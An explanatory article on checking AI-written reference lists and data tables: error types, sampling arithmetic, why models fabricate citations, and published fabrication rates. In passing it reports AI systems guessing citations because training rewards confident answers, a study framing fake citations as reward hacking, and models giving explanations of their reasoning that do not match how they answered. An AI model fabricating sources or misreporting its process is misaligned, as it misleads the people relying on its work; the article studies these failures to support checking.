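# How much to check when AI supplies references or extracts data from documents

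## The decision and the errors at stake

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can draft a literature review by finding or recalling earlier work, citing it, and copying numbers from papers into a table. Some of the citations and numbers will be wrong but look just like the correct ones. Somebody therefore has to check the draft against the papers, which uses up part of the time the draft saved. Statistics can help decide how much to check and which parts.

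In one example, an AI system has drafted a review with 40 references and a table of 2,000 values. It extracted the values, such as sample sizes, doses and effect estimates, from 100 papers supplied as files, taking 20 from each. The 40 references support the text around the table. The person who will sign the review has perhaps two working days to check it.

A common rule is to check every reference but only a sample of the extracted values. Editage, a company that sells publishing services to researchers, tells authors to verify 100% of citations but only to "spot-check" extracted data against the source pages. The 10–20% sample in the same advice applies to screening, which is deciding which papers belong in a review. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from the extraction software maker Nested Knowledge, instead lets experts either verify all extracted values or validate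 the tool as adequate.

The usual reason for the rule is where the text comes from. When a model writes a reference without looking anything up (a *reference from memory*), it assembles the entry from patterns in its training data. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes such entries as combining real author names, plausible titles and prestigious venues. The result looks like a reference whether or not the paper exists. In *extraction from supplied documents*, the right value is in the text the model is given, and the model only has to copy it. A *search-assisted reference*, which the model writes in its own words after a web or database search, falls somewhere between the two.

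*Literature review*, a page from an online course on AI for researchers, takes this reasoning too far when it claims that, because the user supplies the source text, the AI "cannot fabricate what it is summarising". A model can still write a number that the document does not contain, and *AI-Assisted Literature Work*, another set of teaching materials, lists misreading and table-parsing errors among the faults that remain when a model works from sources. The course page also tells students to compare every extraction with the original before using it.

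The same page allows about three minutes to check each citation, or two hours for 40 references. At that rate, checking 2,000 extracted values would take 100 hours. Values from the same paper go faster because the checker opens the file only once, but even at 30 seconds each, checking all 2,000 would take almost 17 hours.

A single bad reference can be enough to incur a penalty. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, now suspends authors for a year on "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, and CERN Courier (2026) gives hallucinated references as an example of such evidence. A wrong dose in row 61 of a table is much harder to notice, though it may do more harm. For medical journals, ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* makes humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI, including both tables and reference lists.

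### Errors in references

A *fabricated reference* points to a work that does not exist. The *Literature review* page gives the example "Chen et al. 2021, Nat Commun 12: 3847", whose DOI (the permanent identifier that a publisher registers for an article) leads to an unrelated paper on metabolomics. Because the link works, readers will notice the error only if they look at the page it opens.

A *metadata error* is a wrong author, title, year, venue, page or identifier in a reference to a real work. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the example of a model-generated reference that lists *Physical Review A* as the journal for an article published in *Physical Review Letters*.

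An *unsupported citation* points to a real work that does not back up the sentence citing it. For example, the review might cite a paper by Cable and colleagues for the claim that their method works only on data from 10x Visium, one brand of equipment for mapping gene activity across a slice of tissue. The paper exists and the reference is correct, but the method works on data from any such platform. The course page shows a search tool making this mistake in a summary.

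Some cases fall between fabrication and bad metadata. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for citation-checking software, sorts errors into 14 types, including real authors attached to an invented title and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. Someone cleaning up a reference list can sort these cases by checking whether the entry corresponds to a real work. If they can identify the work, the entry has a metadata error and needs correcting. If they can't, the reference has to be removed, possibly along with the sentence that relied on it.

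A database lookup can show whether a paper exists and whether its details are right, but not whether it supports the claim it's cited for. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, makes this point about search tools whose software confirms that every reference exists. Somebody has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim, which is why the University of Illinois Library tells students in its *Introduction to Generative AI* not to cite a source they haven't read.

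### Errors in extracted values

Suppose one column of the table is for the number of patients each trial analysed. According to one of the 100 papers, the trial enrolled 120 patients and analysed 112.

If the table has 150, and 150 appears nowhere in the paper, that is an *invented value*, however the number arose. Misreading 112 as 172 also produces an invented value if the paper contains no 172. If the table has 120, that is a *misextraction*, a value that is in the document but is the wrong one for the question. If the cell is blank or reads "not reported" even though the paper gives the number, that is an *omission*.

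A checker can often catch an invented value by searching the file for it, but has nothing to search for when the AI leaves something out. The misextracted 120 does appear in the file, so a search seems to confirm it, and the checker has to read the sentence around the number to find the error.

Published benchmarks make similar distinctions but sometimes define them differently. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) separates omission, hallucination (a value absent from the source) and accuracy errors (a value extracted incorrectly). But its scoring compares the model's answer with a human's, and records a hallucination when the model fills a field the human left empty. The 150 above would therefore count as an accuracy error, since the human would have entered 112. If a paper never states the number analysed and the model enters the number enrolled, that counts as a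 hallucination, even though the number is in the text. A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that few values are invented, because an invented value counts as an accuracy error if the human filled the field.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

The term is even looser for references. Take a real paper, cited with the right title and the wrong first author.

- The software of Xu and colleagues compares titles only, and passes a reference whose title is more than 90% similar, character by character, to one it can find. This reference is valid.
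- Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, multiply together five tests (title, authors, identifier, venue, year), each worth 1 or 0. One failure makes the product 0, and this reference is "fake".
- Rao and Callison-Burch score nine fields separately. This reference has one wrong field out of nine, and it also fails their stricter count of fully correct entries.

These definitions are all legitimate, but they measure different things. Kim and colleagues note that conferences and journals have not agreed on which one to use. A reader therefore can't compare two "hallucination rates" without knowing what each one counts.

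Whether a fabrication rate is a share of papers or of references matters just as much. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit that called a reference fabricated only when it appeared in none of four databases. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the audit's headline figure as a share of papers. According to Tay, the audit covered 97.1 million references in roughly 2.5 million papers, or about 39 per paper. Mistaking the share of papers for a share of references could therefore overstate the risk to a single reference by a factor of up to 39.

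The chance that a list contains a bad reference depends on its length and on the *item error rate* *p*, the share of individual references that are wrong. If errors are independent, a list of *n* references has no errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 40, this is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so the list has about a 33% chance of containing at least one bad reference.

The table below applies "1%" to the 40-reference list under three readings, again assuming independent errors.

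| What the 1% is a share of | Errors to expect in the list | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Single fields, nine per reference | 3.6 wrong fields | 97% |
| Single references | 0.4 wrong references | 33% |
| Whole answers or papers, each with 40 references | 0.01 wrong references | 1% |

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient, but real errors often aren't. A model that retrieves the wrong record gets the author, title and venue wrong together. The same item error rate can therefore affect very different numbers of papers. At a rate of 1%, 20 of the 2,000 values are wrong. If those errors are scattered at random, about 18 of the 100 papers contain at least one. But if the model misread the layout of one paper's main table, all 20 could be *clustered errors* in that paper.

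### What each kind of check delivers

A *full check* compares every item with its source or with an authoritative record. It produces a list of bad items that the checker can correct or delete. Xu and colleagues did a full check of the 2,530 citations that their software had flagged. A team of 16 spent about a month checking them by hand and recorded a verdict for each one.

Even a full check can find only the errors that its comparison reveals. Looking up all 40 DOIs and comparing titles and authors can catch fabricated references but not unsupported citations. Checking every filled cell of the table will turn up invented values and misextractions, but it will miss omissions unless the checker also opens the papers behind the blank cells. Checkers also overlook some errors, and they overlook more by the fifteenth hour.

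A *sample check* examines a random selection of items to infer the error rate of the rest. Rao and Callison-Burch used one to test a language model they had used to grade field errors. They drew 521 of its 3,476 grades (15%) and had a person grade those fields afresh. From this they could judge roughly how far to trust the model's grades overall, but not which of the remaining 2,955 were wrong.

Fixing the errors found in a small sample barely improves the whole table. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 values are wrong and the checker draws 200 at random. On average the sample contains two of the errors, so about 18 remain after those are fixed. The sample is useful because it gives a rough estimate of the table's error rate, which lets the checker decide whether to accept the table, send it back for a new extraction or check every value. But about one time in eight, a sample of 200 from this table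 would contain no errors. How large a sample needs to be depends on the error rate that the checker is prepared to miss.

If one of the 40 references is fabricated and the checker looks up ten at random, the checker will miss it three times out of four. A single fabricated reference can get an author barred from arXiv for a year, so the author needs to know which one it is, and an estimate of the error rate is not much use. The common rule is right about this, but it has weaker grounds for assuming that a few errors among the 2,000 values won't matter. They may have little effect on an average over 100 trials, but they matter if one of them is the dose that a reader looks up.

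The selection also has to be random. "Spot-check" often means checking the first few rows or the values that look odd, and neither supports an inference about the rest of the table. Even a random sample of the whole table estimates only the average error rate, which can hide large differences between papers. Suppose five of the 100 files failed to open and the model filled their 100 cells from memory, getting half of them wrong, while 0.5% of the other 1,900 cells are wrong. A random sample of 200 cells would include about ten filled from memory, about five of them wrong, and about one wrong cell from the other papers. Six errors in 200 give an estimate of 3% for the whole table, although the error rate is 0.5% for the 95 papers the model read and 50% for the five it did not.

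## Establishing how each item was produced, and why that matters

A checker who knew which five files had failed to open would not need a sample to find the bad cells. The model filled those 100 cells from memory, so they all need extracting again, while the other 1,900 need only a lighter check. But the table doesn't show which cells are which, because a number from memory looks the same as one copied from page 6. References have the same problem. The checker has to find out how the AI system produced each item, which is easier with some idea of what a model does when it recalls, searches or copies.

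### How a model writes a reference from memory

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one of the likelier ones. When asked for a paper on some topic, the model starts with a surname that often occurs near that topic in its training text, then adds surnames that often accompany the first. It then adds a year, a title made of the topic's usual vocabulary, a journal that publishes such work, a volume and a page range. The same steps reproduce a real reference if the model has memorised the record, and produce a reference to a paper that doesn't exist if it hasn't.

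*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) examines one such reference. When asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of sorting customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". No such article exists. The journal is real, at least two of the four surnames come from a real paper, and the first words of the title come from another. GPT-4.1 made up the rest of the title and the numbers.

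The entry looks real because reference formats are rigid and, as Xu and colleagues point out, easy to imitate. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write references in eight citation styles, including APA and Vancouver, and the style made no measurable difference to how often the details were wrong.

Models often recall only part of a reference. Of 100 references that Niimi had GPT-4.1 write on computer science topics, 15 were fully correct, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong. Among those 68, titles and first authors began to improve at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. This is probably because blogs and slides mention a paper by its title and first author, and people rarely write out the full author list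 outside a bibliography.

Niimi also found that the year was no more accurate for famous papers than for little-cited ones, and suggests that the model guesses it from when research on the topic was most active. The prompt may have caused some of the errors, because it specified recent papers and included 2023 as the sample year. The four records that Niimi presents as representative errors are all dated 2023.

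A model can also get the reference for a famous paper wrong. Ian Goodfellow and co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 credited them with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which matches neither title. Niimi thinks the model blended several similar records.

Chen and colleagues checked 108,000 references and found that authors were the least accurate field for every model. This probably doesn't contradict Niimi's result for first authors, because Chen's team scored the whole author list as one field, so a single wrong co-author can make it count as an error. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and fell sharply after that, so later references deserve more suspicion. The team also trained simple classifiers to detect wrong fields from the internal activity of one model,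 Qwen2.5-32B. These worked fairly well on the field they were trained on, but a classifier trained on author errors did little better than chance on titles. Chatbot users can't apply this method because they don't see the model's internal activity.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models questions without requesting references, and the citation-detection software found no citations in 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that asking for references triggers the fabrication. The software applied a stricter test to these answers than to the others, and could have missed a bare "(Smith, 2019)". Still, it seems that models seldom give formatted references unless asked, and that a user who asks for ten will tend to get ten, even if the model cannot recall that many.

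### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he finished in 2001. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007). The paper offers a statistical explanation for such errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

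The theory concerns *arbitrary facts*, which nobody can work out from other facts. Birthdays are the standard example, because someone who has never read a stranger's birthday can't deduce it. The answer to 17 + 4,206 is not an arbitrary fact, since people can work it out even if they have never seen that sum before.

Suppose the training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then concern people whose birthdays the training text never gives, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Training rewards a model for matching the statistics of its text, so about 20% of the birthdays the model states will also be for such people. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of those statements will be wrong.

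Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*N* is the number of training statements, and *s*, the *singleton rate*, is the share of those statements that are the only mention of their fact. *m* is the number of wrong answers available for each question, or the smallest number if questions differ. *δ* measures *miscalibration*, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text.

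Suppose *N* is 100 million, *s* is 20% and *δ* is 2%. For birthdays, 2/*m* is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the square-root term is about 1.5%. At least 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 2 = 16% of the model's answers will be wrong. With only a million statements, the square-root term grows to almost 12% and the guaranteed minimum drops to about 6%. With 100,000, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound doesn't guarantee any errors.

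Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier version on small models that predict each word from the few before it, and on large models that learned from examples in their prompts. They report that the theory held up. But the theory depends on its assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a weaker form of the 2023 result, which drops the assumption that all unseen facts are equally probable on average, implies nothing once the training corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen candidates.

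The most important limit is that the bound applies to a model that has just finished *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Companies then train it further on how to answer people, and this *post-training* can teach it to say "I don't know", which doesn't count as an error. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated, so *δ* would be large and the bound would allow an error rate of zero.

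Kalai and colleagues argue that finished chatbots still guess because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of getting a reference right scores 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by declining. They propose telling the model to answer only above a stated confidence, and penalising wrong answers to match. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 on average.

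Whether a model declines to answer also seems to depend on an internal signal of familiarity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found patterns of activity that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. Strengthening these patterns could make the model refuse questions about well-known people, or invent details about unknown ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the study found that the model declined unfamiliar questions by default, and that a "known entity" signal could override this, sometimes wrongly.

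If references work the same way, it would be risky to request a paper by a famous author on a subject that author never wrote about. The familiar name would switch off the model's refusal even though there is no paper to recall.

### What this predicts for obscure and recent works

Kalai and Vempala argue that it is not statistically inevitable for models to invent references, because few papers appear only once. Even a paper that nobody cites is usually listed on its author's CV, on a university web page and in several indexes.

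But the bound applies separately to each type of fact, so the singleton rate could still be high for some kinds of reference. Suppose 1% of the mentions of cardiology papers in the training text are the only mention of that paper, compared with 30% for papers on irrigation in one particular district. The minimum error rates, before the corrections, are then 1% and 30%. A user can also raise the minimum within a subject by asking for lesser-known work, because this excludes the famous papers, whose many mentions kept the singleton rate low. Details within a reference can differ too, because a page range may appear once in the training text while the title appears twenty times.

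A paper published just before the training data ends has had no time to collect mentions, and Kalai and Vempala make an exception for such papers. A paper published later has no mentions at all. Their theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that the questions resemble the training text, but the model has no record of the paper and can only decline, search or guess. This fits Naser's finding that all ten models invented more references when the prompt asked for recent works than when it asked for foundational ones.

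The bound can't be the whole explanation, though. Niimi estimated that GPT-4.1 began to shift from making up details to recalling them once a paper had about 90 citations, and that near-perfect copies became the norm only above roughly 1,250. Such papers have presumably appeared in the training text far more than once. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a cause: the model has to store a great deal besides article titles, and some of the detail gets lost. That would make fabricated references easier to fix than errors about unseen birthdays. It also means that a checker can't skip checking a reference just because the paper is moderately well known. Niimi's thresholds come from 100 references generated by one model, and are too uncertain to use as a cut-off.

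### What changes when the document is in view

When a user supplies a paper, the model can find the number of patients in the text and copy it, so it doesn't need to have memorised it. How often the fact occurred in the training text then matters much less, and the singleton bound doesn't apply. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors here, since anyone who can check the output against the source can filter out whatever doesn't match. They also note that models still make such errors, and add facts that aren't in the document even when told to use nothing else.

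A model can give a wrong answer even when the correct one is in the text it was given. Kalai and colleagues asked a model called DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten tries it answered 2 or 3. Counting letters is difficult for models because they read text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. A similar problem can occur with a PDF if the software that converts the page to text separates the numbers in a table from their row labels before the model receives them.

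Suppose one of the 100 papers reports how many patients had withdrawn from a trial:

| Time | Drug* | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Week 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Week 24 | 14 | 11 |

According to a footnote, the "Drug" column excludes three patients who withdrew before the first dose. The review needs the total number of withdrawals in the drug arm by week 24, which is 17.

A model that returns 9 has used the wrong row, one that returns 11 has used the wrong study arm, and one that returns 14 has found the right cell but missed the footnote. All three numbers appear in the paper, but the correct answer, 17, does not. A checker who relied on searching the file for the number would therefore pass all three misextractions and flag the correct answer.

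It works better to have the model quote the passage behind each value. A program can test whether the passage appears word for word in the file, and a person can read it in a few seconds without searching the paper. If the value is 9, the quoted row shows the mistake because it starts with "Week 12". But the row quoted for a value of 14 looks fine, so the checker will catch that error only by looking at the table and noticing the asterisk.

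Sometimes the model invents the quotation. Suppose a paper's only description of the allocation is "we randomised patients to drug or placebo". A model filling in a column on blinding may enter "double-blind", a reasonable guess about a placebo trial, and support it with the quotation "patients and staff did not know the allocation". The word-for-word test catches this, but not a model that quotes the real sentence and still enters "double-blind". Somebody has to read the sentence to see that it doesn't mention blinding.

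### A working classification

For checking, it is enough to sort items into five classes by how the system produced them. An item's class does not indicate whether the item is right.

| How the system produced the item | Evidence to look for | Errors to look for first |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | No search, lookup or source passage | Fabricated references, wrong details of any kind |
| Searched, then rewritten | A search result that shows this work | Metadata errors, unsupported citations |
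| Copied by program from a database record | A lookup, and an entry identical to the record | A record for the wrong paper, mistakes in the database |
| Extracted with a quoted passage | A passage that is in the file word for word | Wrong row, wrong study arm, missed footnote |
| Calculated or inferred | Code, a formula, or a value that is absent from its passage | Wrong inputs, bad arithmetic, hidden assumptions |

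Copying by program is probably the least familiar of these. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool called clibib that takes a DOI or another identifier and fetches the record that the publisher deposited. No model writes any of the text, so it can't garble an author's name. The lookup can still fail. When they ran it on 1,131 versions of papers, it returned a valid record for 955, nothing for 122, and only a record with the wrong title for the other 54. If the lookup finds nothing, the assistant may write the entry itself, and the entry then counts as searched or from memory. An entry also no longer counts as copied if the assistant retrieves a perfect record but retypes it to fit the journal's style, because retyping can introduce errors.

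Calculated and inferred values, such as the 17 above, need their own class because they can be right without appearing in the source. If the model ran code to add 14 and 3, the checker can confirm the two inputs and accept the sum. If the model produced the sum without running code, the checker has to redo the addition.

### Telling the classes apart

The best evidence of how an item was produced is the log of *tool calls*, meaning the searches, lookups and scripts that the system ran. How much of this log a user can see varies. In the versions that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Google returned both the search queries and the addresses of the pages found, while Anthropic's returned the addresses but not the queries.

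If a complete log contains no search or lookup, and the user supplied no document, the reference came from memory. This can happen even with search switched on, because models sometimes skip it. If the log does contain a search, the reference may still have come from memory rather than from the pages listed, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that models relied heavily on memory even when they could search. The checker has to open the page and see whether the work is there.

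A link in the answer is weaker evidence than a link in the log, because a model can write a DOI from memory. The made-up "Chen et al." reference from the course page had a working DOI that led to somebody else's paper. If the link also appears in the log as a search result, at least the search tool returned it.

The checker can confirm that an entry is a copy by running the lookup again and comparing the two texts, which should be identical down to the punctuation. Asking the model where it got a reference is much less useful because the reply is also generated text. IBM's article raises the problem of a model giving a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. When there is no evidence either way, it is safest to treat the item as coming from memory.

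One product can do all five things in a single session. In the running example, the log might show a dozen searches, 22 successful DOI lookups, 95 opened files and one script. Of the 40 references, 22 match their database records exactly. Another 11 are for works on pages that the searches found, but the model worded these references itself. The other seven appear nowhere in the log and could well be widely cited methods papers that the model added without looking anything up.

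In the table, 1,780 values come with a passage that appears in the right file. The script calculated another 120, all percentages. The remaining 100 values are for the five files that never opened. Those 100 values and the seven untraced references are the place to start checking.

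## Estimating errors in references written from memory

In the running example, seven of the 40 references appear nowhere in the log, so the model probably wrote them from memory. Published error rates for such references run from about 1% to 95%. At the lowest rate, all seven are probably correct, but at the highest, probably no more than one is. Early studies also disagreed. Naser reports that Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Buchanan and colleagues (2024) put GPT-3.5's rate in economics at over 30%.

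Reported error rates vary partly because models differ, but much of the variation comes from how researchers asked for the references and what they counted as wrong. A reader who knows both can narrow the range considerably.

### Rates by model, field and year

In a benchmark published in February 2026, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. In each prompt, they named a field and a representative paper and asked for 10, 20 or 30 related references. They extracted 331,809 references from the replies, and their title-matching software rejected 50.3% of them. The team checked 400 accepted and 400 rejected references by hand and found only eight errors, all of them genuine references that the software had rejected.

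Half of the requests had online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the headline rates combine both halves. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Invalid, all requests | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
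| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 94.9% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

Turning on search made almost no difference to most models' results, and GPT-5 did worse with it. This is probably weak evidence about search itself, because the team reached the models through an intermediary service and warns that the service's search switches may not have activated each company's own search tools. For references written from memory, the "search off" column is safer to use.

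A model's average rate is a poor guide to its rate in any one field. DeepSeek's rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a catch-all category for other computer science, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 97.2% in digital libraries. Averaged over all 13 models, the rate ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries.

Some of these differences may come from the paper named in the prompt. In networking, one of the worst fields, the real paper that models cited most often was about "green traffic engineering" for satellite networks. That paper is not a classic, so it may well have been the one in the prompt. If so, the 73% for networking is closer to a rate for one narrow topic than for the whole field.

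The rate also rose with the publication year on the reference, from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. All 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data can have included few papers from 2025. For models with later training data, the steep rise will come at later publication years. The year on an invented reference is also invented, so these figures don't give the chance that a request for a 2025 paper will fail. They are more useful to someone checking a finished list, who should look up the newest entries first.

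### When the model has to answer

Under the benchmark's prompt, the model "MUST provide exactly" the stated number of references and could not return an empty list or include explanations or apologies. A model that could recall six papers on the topic but had to list ten could comply only by making up four. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a controlled baseline and don't offer them as an estimate of rates in ordinary use.

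The quota can't fully explain the errors, though. The team found no consistent difference in error rate between requests for 10 references and requests for 30, and the longer lists should have had a higher rate if models fabricated only after running out of real papers. Perhaps many models had already run out well before the tenth reference.

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, directly tested the effect of permission to decline. They gave three open-weight models 9,798 questions based on real US court opinions and asked for the cases each court had cited. They then repeated the questions, telling the models not to guess and to say so if they could not verify a citation. They measured the share of failed answers that still named a specific case.

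| Model | Original prompt | Told not to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 98.3% |

The instruction worked quite well on Llama and hardly at all on Mistral. It didn't help any of the three models find the right cases, and correct answers stayed near zero. It is still worth adding to a prompt, because a gap in a reference list does less harm than a fabricated entry.

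Error rates are also harder to interpret when a model sometimes declines to answer. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found that between 10.2% and 98.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half of the time. If the 10.2% counts all its responses, including refusals, then about 20% of the references it supplied were fabricated. The 20% is the relevant figure for someone checking a list, because refusals leave nothing to check. Only two of the 26 models ever declined, so the other rates don't need this adjustment.

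*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study, tests whether models guess because obscure references are hard to recall or because training rewards answers that look well supported. It compares questions whose correct source is real but obscure with questions that have no correct source. Models can recall almost nothing useful in either case, so if difficulty alone explains the guessing, they should behave similarly in both. If the reward matters, their behaviour should differ, because the honest answer differs. The study also follows the same models through successive stages of training to see when fabrication increases.

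### What counts as a match

In March 2026 Naser published an audit of 69,557 references from ten models. His software compared each reference with records in three databases and scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. He counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80. On that basis GPT-5-mini had the lowest error rate, 11.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest, 56.8%.

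With the threshold at 65, the range shrinks to 9.3–23.8%, and Haiku 4.5 drops from 56.8% to 22.8%. These lower rates are probably closer to the true share of fabricated references. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it confirmed that 71 were real papers, so the higher threshold counts many metadata errors as fabrications. Neither threshold cleanly separates fabrications from metadata errors, because a reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and a badly wrong year scores only 60, while one with the right authors and year but a title that is one-third wrong scores 80.

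How much the models appear to have improved also depends on the threshold. From GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, the error rate fell by 34 percentage points under the strict threshold and by seven under the lenient one.

A bigger problem is that the headline rates seem to include references that no model wrote from memory. The error rate was 74.1% for prompts asking for recent papers and 55.0% for prompts asking for seminal papers, but about 42% for the whole audit. Because the overall rate is lower than both, it must include some easier prompts. These were probably the prompts in the appendix that gave the model a list of papers and asked it to pick five. Models make few mistakes at this kind of task. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), where models also cited from papers shown to them, at most 1.2% of citations matched none of those papers.

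The design of Naser's audit implies roughly 600 of these list prompts per model. With five references picked per prompt, they would account for about 3,000 of GPT-5-mini's 3,555 references. The model's 11.4% error rate may therefore mostly reflect copying from a list, and its error rate from memory could be far higher.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models to supply references on 144 questions without using search. They labelled a reference "unresolved" if their software could neither confirm it nor rule it out. With the plainest prompt, 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references existed, 15.7% were fabricated and 46.2% were unresolved. Its fabrication rate could therefore be anywhere from 15.7% to 61.9%, depending on how many of the unresolved references were fabricated.

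The team looked up 35 unresolved references from across the experiment by hand. They judged 16 fabricated and four real, and could not settle the other 15. Applying those proportions to Claude Sonnet's unresolved references gives an overall estimate of about 37% fabricated, 43% real and 20% unknown. A study that had to call every reference real or fake could have reported almost any fabrication rate from 37% to 57% for the same output.

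### Obscure and recent works

Zhao and colleagues also asked the same questions with a strict window of publication years, which always ended in 2025 and was typically five years long. The share of references that the software could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The software couldn't find most of the papers, yet at most 2.6% of any model's references had a year outside the window. Dates that fit the request are therefore not evidence that the papers exist.

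Asking for more references did less damage than asking for newer ones. When the team requested a survey of related work with eight references instead of five, Claude Sonnet's confirmed share rose to 47.5%, perhaps because a broad survey lets a model cite famous papers. Qwen 2.5-14B's fell from 9.0% to 2.0%.

Naser found that the gap between requests for recent papers and requests for seminal ones ranged from 12 points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout.

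Fabrication is also more common on obscure subjects. Naser describes an experiment by Linardon and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In his own audit, the rate was 26.6% for language processing and AI and 50.1% for structural engineering, whose journals are mostly behind paywalls. These two figures use the strict threshold and probably include the list prompts, so the difference between the fields is more informative than either rate.

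Error rates also depend on the kind of source. A country's statutes form a limited set that other texts cite often, and in *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, the best models almost never invented a section from memory. Research papers are harder. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in longer conversations, gives GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode a rate of 75.3% on research questions, more than twice its 33.5% on legal cases. These rates aren't directly comparable with the fabrication rates above.

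### Repetition and agreement between models

A model that has memorised a paper tends to cite it again when someone repeats the request, whereas invented titles usually change each time. Xu and colleagues measured this with a stability score, which is 1 minus the ratio of distinct titles to references. If 100 references contain 42 distinct titles, the score is 0.58.

Valid references were more stable than invalid ones for all 13 models. DeepSeek's stability scores were 0.58 for valid references and 0.23 for invalid ones, and GPT-5's were 0.51 and 0.04. The difference held even for Phi-4, whose invalid references had more opportunities to repeat because they outnumbered its valid ones by about seven to one.

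Naser found a similar pattern when he compared models with each other:

| How often the title appeared | Share that matched a real paper |
|---|---|
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |
| One model, in one of three runs | 28.6% |
| One model, in at least two of three runs | 88.9% |

These figures probably overstate the benefit. If they include the prompts with supplied lists, some of the agreement is automatic, because models that choose from the same list will name the same real papers. Xu and colleagues' results don't depend on such lists, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

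Running a request three times is an easy way to decide which references to look up first, but it can't replace the lookup. About one in nine of the titles that recurred across runs of the same model failed to match, and a matching title may come with the wrong authors or pages. Keeping only recurring titles also discards real papers that a model recalls only occasionally. Those are likely to be the less famous ones, which a reviewer may have most wanted to find.

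### Whether newer models do better

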